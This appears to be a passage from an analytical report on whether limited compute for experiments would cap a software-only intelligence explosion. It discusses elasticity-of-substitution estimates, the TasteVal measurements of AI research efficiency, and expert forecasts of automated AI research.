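The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American factories. Critics at Epoch AI had used that study to argue that a software explosion would soon end. According to Forethought, estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between about 2 and 100. Once research reached its ceiling, software progress would slow down, because each improvement takes more research than the last.

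The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which Forethought sets at 0.5 for convenience. If companies divide their money sensibly, α should roughly equal the share of research spending that goes to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. That would put α at two-thirds and lower the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. This figure is rough because those costs include the final training run as well as experiments.

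A company could raise the ceiling by moving chips from inference to experiments. Suppose it starts with half its research chips on each, and better software then lets each inference chip do a thousand times as much research, while experiments need as much compute as before. At ρ = −0.2, the best split would leave 24% of the chips on inference. But the ceiling is proportional to K, so even moving nearly every chip to experiments would only about double it.

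### Two estimates that disagree

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead uses 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on the fact that computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use computing power in place of researchers should respond by buying much more of it per researcher. In symbols,

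ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of a unit of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, a tenfold rise in pay relative to the price of computing power leads a company to use 100 times as much computing power per researcher. If σ is 0.5, the company uses only about three times as much. Research has a ceiling when σ is below 1.

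Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace computing power. They then tried a second version, in which progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x accounts for learning from smaller models. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

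Both results come from the same price history. Computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it could replace researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, presumably because researchers couldn't do without it.

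The choice between the two versions decides whether a software explosion is plausible at all. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of software, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is the research effort the company gets from its labour and computing power, θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects new progress, and λ allows for duplicated work. If labour can replace computing power (σ above 1), F grows with the AI workforce, and an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1. If it can't (σ below 1), F stops at its ceiling, and φ alone must exceed 1. With made-up values of 0.3 for φ and 0.8 for λ, an explosion happens only if labour can replace computing power. A φ above 1 would mean that human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

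Neither estimate is strong, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both. The second version is the most exposed to this problem, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value throughout. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments implies a very different ratio, though the two sources may count research differently.

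The first version's estimate isn't robust either. Its σ falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would imply a ceiling because it is below 1. They also co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that calls these findings inconclusive.

### Can AI get more out of the same experiments?

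Forethought gives several reasons to expect a high ceiling or none. Factory studies usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to equipment, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Longer studies tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies gradually reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days or weeks.

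The most extreme reply is a thought experiment that Forethought tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt. With enough AIs, a company wouldn't need chips for experiments, because the AIs could work out every multiplication in a training run themselves. In principle, then, thinking can fully replace experiments. Forethought accepts that this isn't feasible in practice. On a fixed set of chips it fails completely, because the AIs run on those same chips. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 140 billion operations to write a single token, so working out one multiplication this way would take over 100 billion times as much computation as doing it directly on the chip.

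A better reply is that research depends on the number of experiments, and improved algorithms reduce the computing power each one needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. K then grows along with L, and the ceiling rises.

The counterargument is that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models. Forethought gives the example of an experiment that uses 1% of a company's computing power. The company can run only 100 of those at a time, however good its software is. If each takes a month, the company gets 1,200 results a year, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a billion.

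Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but weaker evidence that the number of large experiments doesn't matter. Research staff and total computing power grew enormously over the same period and may have made up for the loss.

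The AI would also have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will behave from experiments on small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed x, even 1,000, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion.

Small tests can mislead because some gains depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, was far larger in bigger training runs. An AI that ran only small tests could reject an idea that would work very well in a full-sized model, or choose one whose advantage disappears as models grow.

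Even when a small test gives the right answer, the AI benefits only after someone trains a new model with the improvement. Training a frontier model takes about three months, a delay that faster thinking doesn't remove. The training run also needs chips that could otherwise run AI researchers or experiments.

Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so it thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers about what a company could do with abundant AI labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. It also says that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests that it matters sooner, since a thousand times the labour speeds up research 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ =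 0.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how efficiently AI systems use experiments. It used eight new research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code in every attempt, so that the tested models' programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100.

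Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They compared models with the best human attempt on each task. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

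In the production function, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well has the same effect as having 2.3 times the chips for them, and would raise the ceiling in the first example from 32 to about 74. If efficiency kept doubling every few months, the ceiling would keep rising, and it would no longer be useful to treat K as fixed.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Measured by the best score within the 40 hours, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months. Recent models reached expert-level results much sooner, but there was no sign that their lead at the end of the run was growing faster than before.

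In one test of how well extra thinking can replace experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model began to predict results in advance and to set conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold, but the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. The total cost of a run rose by 53%. If the supply of chips were fixed, the extra tokens would have to come from hardware that could otherwise run experiments.

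### What the test left out

*TasteVal* gave the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose good ones. Other evidence on this is less favourable. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions, but their concrete approaches matched far less well. A good idea that nobody published would count against a model in this test. Experts don't always agree on such choices. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

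The *TasteVal* tasks also had a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts could also see the scores when they worked, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare under equal conditions.

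The experiments in this test ran one at a time on a single chip, whereas AI companies run many at once and at far larger scale. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether AI can use small models to predict how large ones will behave.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented methods among 540 of the models' final submissions, or among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The models mostly tuned or combined known techniques. The human experts did too, so this may partly reflect the tasks. The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The best human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

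### Gains that need little testing

A shortage of chips for experiments would hardly slow execution gains. A programmer can test a new kernel on one chip in a few minutes by checking its output and timing it. A new training method, by contrast, may need a run of 10^23 FLOP to evaluate. At half of an H100's 16-bit speed, that run takes about 56,000 chip-hours, enough for more than 600,000 five-minute kernel tests.

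Work reduction falls in between. Storing an existing model's weights in fewer bits requires little more than running the benchmarks again, unless the developers also retrain the model to tolerate the rounding, as Xiaomi did. A new draft model for speculative decoding has to be trained, but it is small. A new kind of attention usually requires training the main model from scratch.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and less with designing new models. They warn that this could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Work that takes few resources to test often has limited room for improvement. This is true of kernels, whereas other algorithms have become orders of magnitude more efficient. An AI could therefore make most of the available execution gains before a shortage of compute for experiments mattered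 much, then slow down when it had to rely on algorithmic progress.

Algorithmic progress may be easier to test than this suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research has many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel also describes a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text. If filters that help small models also help large ones, this kind of progress needs fewer large experiments. But even when a measure is easy to check, getting a large model's score requires training the model, which takes a lot of compute.

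### Forecasts

Models of self-improvement differ in whether they include computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's model, which produced an explosion in 49% of simulations, deliberately leaves it out, so a shortage would lower that share. Cunningham and colleagues include it. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that progress would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it is rising.

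That estimate doesn't include gains from choosing experiments better. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to the same model, progress became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI did all of the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, this happened only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Adding their results to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model raised the chance that better research judgment alone would set off an explosion from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the results assume that the recent trend continues and holds for much larger experiments.

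In 2025 Forethought put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. It defined a software explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year with no new hardware.

Experts still disagreed widely in November 2026. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed development. Later that month, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected progress to accelerate greatly after that.

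Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20%, saying the evidence was too weak to justify a higher figure, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. The 10 to 20% estimate is for a feedback loop that continues for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips, so an AI that made itself ten or twenty times faster and then stalled would fall well short.
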